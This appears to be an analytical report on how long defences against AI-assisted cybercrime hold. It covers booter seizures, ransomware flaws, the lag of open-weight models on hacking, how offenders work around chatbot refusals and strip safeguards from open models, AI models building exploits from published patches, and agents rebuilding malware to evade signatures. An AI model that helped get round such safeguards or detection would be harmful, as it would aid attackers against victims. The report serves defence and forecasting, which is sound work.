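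Sellers of stolen cards and malicious software resemble today's AI-using hackers more than drug dealers do. The ordinary Digital Fraudsters took the fewest precautions overall. Van de Laarschot and van Wegberg suggest these fraudsters saw less risk than drug sellers did. At least 35 countries can impose the death penalty for drug offences, and mailing parcels creates evidence that downloads don't. Drug sellers also earned far more in total, so some may have paid for expert help.

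Criminologists call an offender's knowledge of how investigators gather evidence "forensic awareness". Earlier research that van de Laarschot and van Wegberg review suggests that this awareness depends partly on the punishment offenders expect. People who only download child abuse images often know little about technology and are easy to identify, while those who produce the images take great care. If so, a wave of arrests among AI-using hackers would make some of the others more careful. Lack of information is not the main obstacle to better security. Users of darknet markets have exchanged security advice for years, as *How darknet market users learned to worry more and love PGP* (2022) documents, yet almost 40% of Hansa vendors never switched on the extra login check available to all of them.

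### Booters that police closed twice

In December 2022 the FBI seized the web addresses of 48 booters, sites that rent out denial-of-service attacks. That was about half of those operating. In May 2023 police seized the addresses of 11, nine of which they had already closed once. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) compared the two rounds using visits to the seized addresses, four collections of attack records, and forum and Telegram messages.

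After the first round, 23 of the 48 booters (48%) never came back. The rest returned after a median of 19 hours. After the second round, all 11 returned, after a median of 42 hours. If each had still had a 48% chance of giving up, the chance of all 11 returning would have been 0.52¹¹, or less than one in a thousand. The first round had evidently driven out the less committed operators, so those who remained were more persistent on average, even if no individual had changed.

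Some individual operators did change their behavior. The median time between registering a new address and getting the site running fell from 8 hours after the first round of seizures to 2 hours after the second. The share of seized addresses registered in the United States, where the FBI can most easily seize them, fell from 88% in the first round to 69% in the second. The true fall may have been larger, because operators who had moved out of the FBI's reach were less likely to appear in the second group. Vu and colleagues caution that the groups are too small for reliable statistical tests.

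At least one operator had prepared a replacement site before being caught. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) describes a booter that the FBI closed in December 2018. Its replacement used an address registered the previous June and was among the world's million most popular websites within three days.

Booter operators, though, made their revived sites easy for customers to find. Of the 25 sites that returned after the first round, 19 used an address that closely resembled the old one, as did all 11 that returned after the second. Operators also announced the new addresses on public Telegram channels, which the researchers and the police could read too. Even so, the revived sites received 80–90% fewer visits than before.

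Most customers took no precautions either. Only about 2% of visits to the seized sites came through a public proxy, which hides the visitor's address. Requests through proxies peaked two weeks after the first round and then declined. Many customers wrongly believe that renting an attack is legal, but Vu and colleagues saw that belief fading on one large forum, where more people expected arrests.

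### How quickly ransomware authors correct their mistakes

Ransomware allows a more exact measurement of how long this advantage lasts, because defenders can often tell when a gang has fixed a flaw that let victims recover their files for free. How quickly gangs fix such flaws depends heavily on whether anyone tells them about the flaws.

Researchers at the security company Emsisoft noticed a flaw in DarkSide's ransomware on 12 December 2020, according to the company's *Hitting the BlackMatter gang where it hurts*. They quietly helped victims for a month. On 11 January 2021 another company, Bitdefender, released a free recovery tool, and DarkSide announced a fix the next day. ProPublica's *The Colonial Pipeline Ransomware Hackers Had a Secret Weapon* (2021) reports that the gang thanked Bitdefender for its help. In 2014 CryptoDefense's developer corrected a flaw less than 24 hours after a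 security company described it. Avaddon's developers also patched their program after a doctoral student published a recovery method, and Binary Defense reports that they compensated affiliates who had lost ransoms.

Flaws last longer when defenders keep quiet about them. Defenders used a flaw in the Rhysida ransomware for nine months before somebody else published it, according to Risky Biz News' *Rhysida ransomware secretly decrypted nine months ago*. Krebs on Security describes how a company quietly helped nearly two dozen victims of a gang called Zeppelin. These cases probably overstate slightly how well secrecy works, because flaws that gangs notice within days are less likely to be reported. SearchSecurity says flaws can last anywhere from hours to months.

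Offenders learn quickly from being exposed if they find out exactly what they did wrong. A gang whose victims stop paying knows only that something has changed, and an operator may not even know that investigators have copied its server.

Correcting one mistake doesn't prevent the next. Emsisoft's researchers suspect that DarkSide's flaw arose when the gang began working with affiliates and had to generate ransomware for many more people. DarkSide returned in July 2021 as BlackMatter and soon made a change to its program that again let victims recover their files. Emsisoft used that flaw until the gang fixed it, and knew of flaws in about a dozen other active ransomware families. Some mistakes can't be undone. SC Media explains that if a gang's private keys leak, defenders can safely publish a tool that uses them, because no later patch will change the files the gang has already locked.

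New programs still have flaws. *Хакеры требуют деньги, F6 возвращает файлы бесплатно* (Antipov, 1 December 2026) reports that the Russian security company F6 found a way to recover files locked by HScript ransomware less than a month after it appeared. Check Point's *HYFLOCK Ransomware Evolution and Encryption Weaknesses* (2026) follows another ransomware family through four generations and describes weaknesses that allow partial file recovery. Old flaws can survive for years in kits that offenders sell for a single payment, because buyers may not install updates.

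Some mistakes by attackers leave victims worse off. VECT, a ransomware service that appeared in December 2025, handles encryption so badly that it destroys data, and Check Point Research's *VECT ransomware by design wiper by accident* found the same fault in its versions for three kinds of system. The Sicarii ransomware appeared the same month. Its victims can't recover their files even if they pay, and researchers at the security company Halcyon suspect that its developers relied too much on AI to write the code, according to Computer Weekly's *Broken decryptor leaves Sicarii ransomware victims adrift*. Forecasts that count amateurish mistakes as a defensive advantage should exclude mistakes like these.

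### A model of the careless share

These histories include people who learned, people who left and people who replaced them. A simple model shows how the three combine. Suppose every newcomer starts out careless. Each month a fraction L of the careless operators learn to be careful, a fraction M of all operators leave, and the total population grows by a fraction G. Newcomers must replace those who leave and also supply the growth, so they amount to M + G of the population each month. If c is the careless share, it changes each month by

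(M + G) − (M + G + L) × c

The share stops changing when this equals zero, which happens at

c = (M + G) ÷ (M + G + L)

If 10% of careless operators learn to be careful each month (L), 5% of all operators leave (M) and the population does not grow, the careless share settles at 5 ÷ 15, or 33%. In a population of 1,000, that is about 333 people. Each month about 33 of them learn and 17 leave, and 50 careless newcomers replace them. The share therefore stays at 33%, even though every operator who stays long enough becomes careful.

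If the population grows by 5% a month, the careless share is 10 ÷ 20, or 50%. That rate would nearly double the number of operators in a year, so it can't last indefinitely. Once growth stopped, the share would fall back towards 33%, with half of the drop coming in a little over four months.

The same model can include AI that helps operators avoid mistakes, or that leads them into new ones.

| Change, with 5% monthly growth | Careless share |
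|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Operators learn twice as fast | 33% |
| Half of newcomers start out careful | 25% |
| Each month, 5% of careful operators become careless again | 60% |

Safer tools for beginners would therefore reduce carelessness more than faster learning would. The last row covers cases like DarkSide's, in which an experienced group changes its methods and makes a new kind of mistake. AI could easily cause such mistakes too if it leads operators to adopt unfamiliar software every few months.

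In this model, the careless share stays the same even if police catch careless operators faster. Every careful operator was once careless, so early arrests also reduce the number who stay active long enough to learn. Suppose 50 newcomers arrive each month and there is no growth. If 5% of careless operators leave each month, the population settles at 333 careless and 667 careful. If police raise that figure to 15%, it settles at 200 careless and 400 careful. The careless share is still 33%, but there are 267 fewer careful operators. Catching beginners is therefore worthwhile even for a police force that worries mainly about experts, provided that extra recruits don't replace those caught.

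All these rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for people who commit crimes with AI. The model also treats carelessness as a single trait that people either have or don't, although Hansa's biggest drug sellers were careful about logging in and less careful about cashing out.

### How much of the harm careless people do

Even if half of all operators are careless, they may cause much less than half the harm. If a careful operator does h times as much harm as a careless one, the careless operators' share of the harm is

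c ÷ (c + (1 − c) × h)

If half of operators are careless (c = 50%) and a careful operator does ten times as much damage as a careless one (h = 10), careless operators cause 0.5 ÷ 5.5, or about 9%, of the damage. Defenders who caught every careless operator would then have dealt with half the offenders but only that share of the damage.

The booter market looked somewhat like this. Two large services accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported on their own websites, and they survived both rounds of seizures. Attacks fell by 20–40% after the first round but recovered within about six weeks, and they did not clearly fall after the second. Christmas may explain part of the first fall, since attacks often decline then.

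The people behind two recent AI cases, the Bissa scanner and the Mexican government breach, did serious harm even though they left their work open to the internet. AI may let careless people do harm on a scale that once required a disciplined group. But investigators learned of both cases because of the operators' mistakes, so the cases can't show how much damage careful operators were doing at the same time.

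### Ignorance, tools and the needs of the trade

Offenders are also likely to stop making different mistakes for different reasons. The young man who gave an AI agent his résumé apparently didn't think about who might read the log. This kind of ignorance fades as a person gains experience or sees someone else get caught. It remains common among offenders only because new ones keep arriving.

Other mistakes come from software's default settings. Hansa required everyone to pay in cryptocurrency and connect through Tor, a network that conceals users' IP addresses, so even the least experienced vendor had the same basic protection as the most experienced. After Dutch police took over Hansa, they turned off the encryption of private messages, and every user lost that protection at once without becoming any less careful.

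Session logs belong in this group because coding agents save them automatically. A single update to a popular agent could change that and sharply reduce the evidence about lone operators within months, even if offenders learned nothing. Developers have good reasons to keep saving the logs, since honest users need them to resume a task or find out what went wrong. Still, this part of the defenders' advantage depends on decisions by a few software makers, so forecasters should watch their releases as well as what offenders do.

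The mistakes that last longest come from the criminal business itself, because a seller has to be findable, a recruiter has to talk to strangers, and an extortionist has to give the victim some way to reply. According to Anthropic, one ShinyHunters affiliate sold stolen card details through a public shop whose address imitated the French national police's, and customers reached it through Telegram. Cardiet describes a ransomware group, Devman, that was recruiting affiliates while its management systems were open to the internet. TeamPCP taunted victims in public and gave an interview to Forbes.

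Offenders can reduce this exposure but not eliminate it. In September 2021 somebody leaked a BlackMatter ransom note containing a private link to the gang's negotiation page, and strangers used the link to insult the gang. BlackMatter then tightened its checks on who could enter, which also shut out Emsisoft researchers who had been using the page to identify victims. The gang still had to admit victims because it needed to negotiate with them to get paid.

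Better AI won't remove these needs, so they should keep helping investigators as long as offenders have to deal with strangers. They help much less against spies. A state group that recruits through an intelligence service and has no customers to reassure will make nearly all its mistakes out of ignorance or because of its tools.

### What recovered logs can't show

Exposed session logs can't establish that most offenders who use AI are careless, because careful operators rarely leave logs to read. An analyst who infers this from fifty logs is showing a form of survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions from one side of a selection process. The bias usually comes from studying only those who lasted, such as companies still in business, but here the operators who last are the ones missing from the logs.

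Carelessness can be much more common among the operators investigators catch than among operators as a whole. Suppose that in a given year investigators find 30% of careless operators and 1% of careful ones. If 100 of 1,000 operators are careless, investigators will find 30 careless operators and 9 careful ones, so 77% of their cases will involve carelessness. If 500 are careless, they will find 150 careless operators and 5 careful ones, or 97%. Carelessness is five times as common in the second population, but an analyst would see mostly careless operators in both sets of cases.

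Trends in log recovery are hard to interpret for the same reason. If investigators recover fewer logs next year, offenders may have become more careful, a developer may have changed a default, or fewer people may have been looking. More recovered logs could mean only that more offenders are using agents.

Investigators could get a better estimate by taking a random sample of intrusions that victims had reported and spending a fixed time on each, looking for an exposed server, a recoverable log or a reused identity. If they found such evidence in 20 of 200 cases, the true rate for reported intrusions would probably be between 6% and 15%. They could repeat this every year with the same search effort. The method would miss intrusions that nobody noticed, which are likely to be the work of the most careful operators.

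Seized markets and forums also help, since their records cover every member, as Hansa's did. But even a complete snapshot shows only how fast people learn relative to how fast newcomers arrive. The model predicts a careless share of 40% if 6% learn each month and newcomers make up 4% of the population, and also if those figures are 15% and 10%. The difference matters a great deal when forecasting whether a particular operator will still be careless in six months.

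To measure learning directly, researchers would have to follow the same people over time. AI companies could do some of this by reviewing the history of accounts they have banned and recording, month by month, when each user made a revealing mistake and whether they repeated it. They would need to include accounts caught for other reasons, such as the kind of code the user requested, because otherwise the study would again consist mostly of people who had made revealing mistakes.

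## How long access limits, patches and detection hold offenders back

Some defences work even when offenders avoid careless mistakes, such as leaving a server open or showing an AI their résumé. AI companies can restrict access to their strongest models or train them to refuse criminal requests. Software makers can fix a flaw before anyone exploits it, and security teams can stop intruders without identifying them. These advantages are also temporary, but it is easier to measure how long they last than how long offenders stay careless, because model releases and software updates have dates.

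### Access to the strongest models

An access window opens when a company builds a model better than anything offenders can use and limits who may use it. It closes when offenders gain access to that model or someone releases an open-weight model that is about as capable.

Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, carry extra safeguards against harmful cyber tasks. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with either in the operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The hackers it caught had all used its Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that the safeguards work, because Mythos Preview appeared only in April 2026 and Anthropic can't report misuse it didn't notice.

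Someone misused these models for illicit distillation (training one model on another's answers without permission). Distillation could give an open-weight model some of a restricted model's ability without anyone stealing the original.

Limits on the strongest models also don't cover the models anyone can buy access to. An offender with a stolen API key can use those immediately, so the only remaining safeguards are refusals, monitoring and bans.

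### How far behind open-weight models are

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) compares models on an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI. The best open-weight model in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The best closed models had reached 171 by then. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

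Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a slightly shorter lag in July. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that Z.ai's earlier model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months before it. In an attack on a simulated company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. In 2025, AISI had mostly measured gaps of six to ten months. The American standards agency NIST also rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability as similar to that of a closed model released four months earlier.

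The British and Epoch AI figures differ partly because AISI compared release dates, while Lee and Barry measured how long ago closed models had reached the level of the best open model available in October. Lee and Barry's lag grows by a day every day, then drops suddenly when a better open model comes out. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, about five months after the closed models it matched. No better open model had appeared on the index by mid-October, so the lag had grown to between six and seven months. Release dates are the better guide to how long today's best closed model will stay out of offenders' reach.

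One release can greatly narrow the gap between open and closed models. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that British and American testers gave Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, a score of 32.2% in July, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. That month, AISI cautioned that its results could not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that closed ones made in April. Moonshot released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found it about level with Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security measures. On these networks, an open model reached the level of June's best closed models about five months later, though neither it nor Mythos 5 completed the hardest network.

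The lag also depends on the task. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat two leading American models at finding known security flaws but trailed both at turning flaws into working attacks. General comparisons can also mislead. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind on 3 December, but its comparison was not specific to hacking. A forecaster should use the lag for the relevant step of the offence.

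### Whether developers can hold the window open

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less useful to criminals by removing material about cyberattacks from its training. In Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

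The cuts reduced the score only modestly, but they doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. This would matter to an offender who needs several exploits to work in a row. If the tasks are independent, the chance of solving three in a row falls from about 74% (0.905³) to about 53% (0.81³). The higher failure rate matters much less to an offender who can move on to another target after a failure.

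Offenders can also choose a different model. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model, solved 85.7% in the same test. The access window depends on the most capable model anyone releases, so one developer's restraint achieves little unless its rivals match it.

Z.ai instead delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Two weeks may be enough to fix a few urgent flaws, but replacing old equipment across a large organisation takes far longer.

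Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that it is no longer possible to keep powerful hacking abilities in well-meaning hands. That is probably right in the long run, but a head start of a few months can still be valuable. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April after getting access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (Mozilla, 2026) credits better models and Mozilla's improved methods of using them. Other organisations may gain less, since many lack early access or enough programmers to use it.

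### How much refusals slow offenders down

Researchers disagree about how well the safeguards on public models work. Hughes and colleagues found encouraging evidence on criminal forums that these safeguards help stop new kinds of harm from growing. Workarounds also expired quickly, so offenders had to keep looking for new ones. But Cisco Talos concluded from operators' session logs that safeguards "did not provide much protection", because most operators got what they wanted without sophisticated techniques.

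The two groups of researchers studied different people. Forums include beginners who complained about a refusal and gave up, while detailed session logs come mainly from people who kept going long enough to build something. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model for criminal help. After a refusal, 700 give up, and 270 of the other 300 get what they want. An analyst with logs from only those 300 would see safeguards fail 90% of the time, even though the safeguards stopped 730 of the 1,000 people.

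Talos was also studying requests that are hard to judge. Honest security testers need many of the same scans and exploits as criminals, and a model usually can't check who owns the target computer. Refusals should work better against requests with no plausible innocent purpose. The Telegram fraudster whose logs Trend Micro analysed, for example, gave up on a self-spreading program when Gemini refused to write it. Refusals can also come too late. The model that objected to the botnet owner's plans had already built the basic attack tool.

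Even weak safeguards take up offenders' time, though organised offenders can spread that time across many people. Suppose a workaround takes five hours to find and lasts a week. Someone working alone loses five hours every week, while a seller who supplies the same workaround to 100 customers spends three minutes per customer finding it. Safeguards therefore slow isolated beginners most, and crime-as-a-service can remove much of the delay.

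Defenders lose this advantage on a given task once an open-weight model can do it, because whoever runs the model can remove its safeguards. AISI's testers found that safeguards hardly hindered them. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that SaferAI, a safety non-profit, gave it. Safeguards on closed models are therefore most useful against the hardest tasks, and much less useful against something like a scam message, which open models already write well.

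AI companies could settle much of the dispute with their own records. They could take a random sample of refused requests and count how many users gave up, how many tried again, and how many eventually succeeded. They couldn't follow users who switched to another company's model, so the count would overstate how many gave up.

### The race between patches and exploits

Until somebody installs a patch, a computer is safe only while offenders can't yet exploit the flaw. If both clocks start when the flaw becomes public, then:

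days exposed = days to repair − days to exploit

A company that repairs a flaw before offenders can exploit it has no exposure. If the repair takes 30 days and offenders need 20 days to exploit the flaw, the company is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the offenders' time to 2 days, the exposure rises to 28 days, even though the company is no slower than before. It would have to finish the repair in 12 days to bring the exposure back to 10.

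Offenders can find a flaw by comparing the old and new versions of a patched program. Turning the flaw into a working attack used to take scarce expertise. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team gave 18 recent Firefox security patches to Mythos Preview, which built working exploits for 8 flaws. It also produced 8 full attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. If an attacker had the same 8-in-18 chance with each new Firefox patch, and the attempts were independent, trying three patches would produce at least one exploit about 83% of the time (1 − (10/18)³).

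By October an open-weight model could do similar work. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) had GLM-5.3 study Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model produced working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. It worked in an offline test environment without human input, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). It built web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer and send them to an attacker.

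These attacks were less powerful than Anthropic's, which could run an attacker's code on the victim's computer. The same approach failed against Google's Chrome, although Bogaart and colleagues think better instructions or a stronger model could change that. The price is still worrying, because 100 victims would cover the cost of an exploit if the files stolen from each were worth $10.

A fix can be delayed at two points. Software makers control the first delay, between publishing a fix and shipping it in an update, when even careful users have nothing to install. Ament and colleagues tested attacks during this delay. Software makers could remove most of it by preparing fixes in private and publishing them with the finished update, though this is hard for projects that develop their code in public. Users and their employers control the second delay, between receiving an update and installing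 it.

Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after it ships a fix, to protect people who update late. This protects them less if an attacker's model can work from the fix alone.

Finding flaws rapidly can make things worse for a while, because attackers can study every published fix and organisations have more updates to deal with. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of critical flaws that people named "Black October". Emergency responders were under strain, and Lambert takes this as a sign that the system is working.

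Patching will keep working only if the people who install the patches can keep up. Suppose an organisation can install 50 patches a month but receives 80. After six months it has a backlog of 180, which is more than three and a half months' work. If it installs patches in the order they arrive, an urgent one waits that long. Starting with the flaws that offenders are already exploiting would help more than a small increase in overall speed.

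An average patching time can also hide the machines most at risk. A company that patches 95% of its 2,000 computers within a week still has 100 exposed, and an attacker may need only one. To estimate how long attackers can exploit a flaw, a forecaster should therefore look at how long the slowest important systems take to patch.

### Detection when offenders rebuild their tools

Security products often recognise malicious software by its signature, a pattern taken from a known sample. Attackers used to be able to use a tool until defenders published its signature, and then had to spend time and money on a replacement. The Russian espionage group GTG-20006 has automated this replacement by having AI agents rebuild its tools whenever a security product detects them.

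Suppose defenders take D days to recognise a new version and attackers take R days to replace it. The share of time in which the attackers have a working, undetected tool is:

D ÷ (D + R)

If defenders take 5 days to recognise a new version of a tool, and attackers then take 20 days to rebuild it, the tool is undetected 20% of the time. If agents cut the rebuilding time to half a day, that share rises to about 91%, and defenders would have to recognise each new version within three hours to bring it back to 20%. Signatures would still stop offenders who reuse old tools, but they would be a poor main defence against a group that rebuilds its tools this quickly.

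Anthropic says attackers can outpace detection in this way "at least in theory". The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Several of its most useful actions did not depend on what its software looked like, so Anthropic's account suggests that defences aimed at those actions would last longer than defences that try to recognise the software.

| What the group did | Does rebuilding its software help? | Control that could still work |
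|---|---|---|
| Installed malicious programs on Windows computers | Yes, against signatures | Let only approved programs run |
| Stopped infected computers from receiving security updates | No | Raise an alert when a computer stops updating |
| Tricked people into approving a sign-in to their email accounts | No | Disable that sign-in method for people who don't need it |
| Registered its own devices on victims' systems | No | Require approval for every new device |
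| Copied whole mailboxes | No | Limit bulk copying and raise an alert |

These controls should outlast signatures because they target something attackers have to do. A spy who wants a mailbox has to copy it, whatever program does the copying. But honest employees also get new phones and move old email, so there will be false alarms. Attackers can also avoid alerts by copying more slowly. If a system allows 500 messages a day without an alert, an intruder can still copy a mailbox of 15,000 in 30 days. The limit still gives defenders those 30 days to notice, when they might otherwise have had minutes.

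Attackers also can't rehearse against these controls as easily as against a security product installed on their own machine. They usually can't find out in advance which devices a particular ministry will question or which of its accounts is a decoy. An intruder already inside may be able to read some of the rules, so organisations should restrict access to them.

Today's AI tools are noisy on a network, which gives defenders a separate advantage, but tests of hacking ability may not show when that advantage is about to disappear. In July, AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so a model could score well while making enough noise to get caught in a real company. Tests that penalize alerts would be more useful to forecasters. If scores on those tests rise quickly, quiet tools are probably close.

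### Calculating the defenders' margin

A head start helps only if defenders finish their work before it runs out. This simple calculation compares the two:

margin = lag before open access + offenders' time to make it routine − defenders' time to deploy

Suppose a closed model gains a new hacking ability today. Lee and Barry's estimate suggests that an open-weight model will match it in about 6.5 months. Assume offenders then need 3 months to make using it routine, and defenders need 12 months from today to deploy a countermeasure across their systems. The defenders' margin is 6.5 + 3 − 12 = −2.5 months, so they finish two and a half months after offenders begin using the ability routinely.

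Only the 6.5-month lag between releases is measured, and even that may be too high. If the lag is about five months, the margin is −4 months. The 3-month figure is a guess based on leaked tools, which offenders first reused within weeks but took months to use widely. The 12-month figure will vary greatly between a small firm and a hospital network.

| Change to the example | Lag | Offenders' time | Defenders' time | Margin in months |
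|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 3 | 12 | −2.5 |
| Open-weight developers all wait two more weeks | 7 | 3 | 12 | −2 |
| Offenders take twice as long | 6.5 | 6 | 12 | +0.5 |
| Defenders finish in nine months | 6.5 | 3 | 9 | +0.5 |
| Offenders use a public model through a stolen key | 0 | 3 | 12 | −9 |

For the margin to rise to zero, the lag would have to grow by 38%, offenders' time grow by 83%, or defenders' deployment time shrink by 21%. Deployment time needs the smallest proportional change and is probably also the easiest to change, because an organisation can speed up its own work without anyone else's agreement. Lengthening the lag by 2.5 months would take the equivalent of five two-week delays, observed by every leading open-weight developer. Police can slow offenders down, but the booters that came back within hours or days show how difficult that is.

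Speeding up deployment costs money and may cause breakdowns, so organisations should consider the order of the work as well as its pace. If the organisation in the example protects its systems at a steady rate over 12 months, about 79% will be protected when offenders arrive after 9.5 months. The delay does little harm if the remaining 21% are isolated machines with nothing valuable on them, but if they are the old systems that run a hospital's operating theatres, the organisation should have started with them, even if they were the hardest to fix.

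The starting date matters even more. The example assumes defenders begin when a closed model first shows the new ability. If they wait until offenders can download an equivalent model, they lose the whole 6.5-month lag and finish nine months late.

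## Making a dated forecast and checking it

A company that plans around its advantage over offenders is relying on a forecast, and it should be able to check later whether that forecast was accurate. "AI will make email fraud worse" is too vague to test. A testable forecast specifies an event, a date, a probability and how to determine whether the event happened.

### A stage for each step

Offenders take up AI at different speeds for different steps of an offence, so a single date for "AI-run fraud" would hide most of what a forecaster knows. Four stages cover most steps:

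- **Tried:** there is at least one credible case.
- **Useful to experts:** skilled offenders repeatedly get results.
- **Routine:** investigators find AI doing the step in at least half of a random sample of cases.
- **Sold as a service:** at least three independent sellers offer something that unskilled customers can use, and are still trading six months later.

The last test is strict because criminals sold "dark AI" chatbots well before those were of much use to anyone.

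The table applies these stages to the email fraud script in Cisco Talos' *Describing attacks with crime script analysis* and adds a row for moving the money. The stages are judgements based on incomplete evidence, and the probabilities are illustrative.

| Step | Stage now | Obstacle to the next stage | Chance of reaching it by 31 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research the victim | Useful to experts | Small organisations publish little about who makes payments | 70% (routine) |
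| Write the message | Routine | Ordinary chatbots do this well, so few people need a special service | 40% (sold as a service) |
| Deliver it | Useful to experts | Email providers limit accounts that behave oddly | 30% (routine) |
| Answer the victim's questions | Tried | Artificial voices can be slow to reply | 65% (useful to experts) |
| Move the money | No confirmed use | Fraudsters need bank accounts that nobody has flagged | 60% (tried) |

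The entry for answering questions is based mostly on advertisements. Dupont and colleagues quote a seller who in May 2025 offered a system that would phone victims and talk "exactly like a real person". Another developer was building a similar system and asked forum members how to make it respond faster. Neither post proves that the systems fooled anyone.

A flagged bank account can stop an otherwise successful fraud, even if AI wrote the scam messages perfectly. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes a house buyer in Missouri who sent over $1.3 million to a fraudulent account in March 2025. The FBI had the account frozen. A month later, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The city's bank could recall the payment because the receiving bank already knew about the account.

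Forecasters shouldn't multiply the table's probabilities as if the steps were independent, because one better model could advance research, delivery and answering questions all at once. The chance that all three advance by the end of 2027 could be as high as 30%, the lowest of the three figures, whereas multiplying them gives 14% (0.7 × 0.3 × 0.65).

### The Stand-Alone Complex and vibercrime

Hughes and colleagues describe two futures at opposite ends of the range. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", named after an idea in the Japanese animated series *Ghost in the Shell*, one person runs a "crime gang in a box", whose AI agents do work that now takes several specialist services. It would still need some human labour, because home-made software breaks and police, technology companies and rival criminals would keep interfering with it.

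In "vibercrime", offenders adopt AI piecemeal. Skilled programmers work somewhat faster but spend part of the time they save checking the AI's code. Beginners put large numbers of fragile products they don't understand on the market. The structure of the trade stays roughly the same.

| Would favour the Stand-Alone Complex | Would favour vibercrime |
|---|---|
| Customers buy one product that finds victims, defrauds them and collects the money | Customers still buy hosting, mailing and laundering from separate sellers |
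| An operator's system earns money for weeks with little repair | Operators spend much of their time fixing AI-written software |
| Automated gangs fight over hijacked computers and payment services | Prices for criminal software fall and sellers struggle to make money |

Up to July 2026, activity on the forums looked much more like vibercrime than the Stand-Alone Complex. Users complained that faults were accumulating in their AI-written projects, and many reported falling prices for software work. Hughes and colleagues saw only "glimmers" of the Stand-Alone Complex, mainly among people who run large networks of fake accounts and websites for advertising money.

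Hughes and colleagues expect the solo hacker to return to prominence in both scenarios. A growing number of successful offenders who work alone would therefore hardly help to decide between them, though it might look like strong evidence for the Stand-Alone Complex.

The scenarios are meant as a way to think about trends and have no dates. A forecaster could make the more extreme one testable by asking whether, by 31 December 2027, a court record or independent investigation will describe one person's AI agents choosing victims and collecting money from at least ten of them over 30 days, with no human help after setup.

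Suppose the forecaster starts at 15%. Evidence that is twelve times as likely if such systems are coming as if they aren't, such as a complete product with satisfied customers, should raise the forecast to about 68%. A rise in solo offenders that is 80% likely if the systems are coming and 70% likely if they aren't should raise it from 15% to only 17%.

### Indicators and how they mislead

Indicators let a forecaster update before the final date, but offenders, sellers and even the police can distort them.

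Benoît Dupont proposed tracking the share of criminal adverts that mention AI. He told Help Net Security that crossing certain thresholds could show when AI crime was moving from an experimental phase to an industrial one. He also warned that advertising doesn't mean adoption. Sellers can relabel old products as AI or post the same advert fifty times. Police could also distort the figure if they followed a suggestion from Dupont and colleagues to flood criminal markets with bogus products and destroy buyers' trust. Counting established sellers instead of adverts would remove some of this noise.

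Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking what sellers charge for images that mainstream AI services refuse to make. In 2023 one seller charged $1 for a faked nude picture and $75 for 90 of them. If safeguards work, sellers should remain scarce and their prices fairly high. A falling price is harder to interpret, because it could mean weaker safeguards, more competition or a switch to open-weight models. Scammers can also advertise a low price for something they never deliver, so the useful figure is what buyers pay for a service that works.

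One member of the Dread forum offered $120 an hour in 2025 for help finding and setting up AI models for illegal questions. More adverts like this would suggest growing demand for AI specialists. But if the tools become easy enough, offenders will stop needing specialists, and the number of adverts could fall just as adoption rises sharply. Some adverts may also be traps set by police or thieves. Data on pay and the number of people offering their services would help to explain why the number of adverts had changed.

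The share of investigated cases in which agents carried out the attack comes closest to what a forecaster wants to know. In the public ledger of AI hacking incidents it is about 9%, but published reports favour dramatic cases, and security companies can use the word "autonomous" too loosely. A better measure would use a random sample of cases and a fixed definition, such as an agent choosing and completing five consecutive steps. Two analysts would grade each case independently. Even then, attackers who leave no logs would make the share look too low.

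### A forecast for email fraud in 2027

This forecast illustrates the method. The question is whether the FBI will list at least 28,000 complaints of business email compromise for calendar year 2027, and the answer should be available in about April 2028.

The FBI received 21,489 such complaints in 2023, 21,442 in 2024 and 24,768 in 2025. The count rose 15.3% in two years, all of it in the second. If it rises by the same percentage between 2025 and 2027, it will reach about 28,500.

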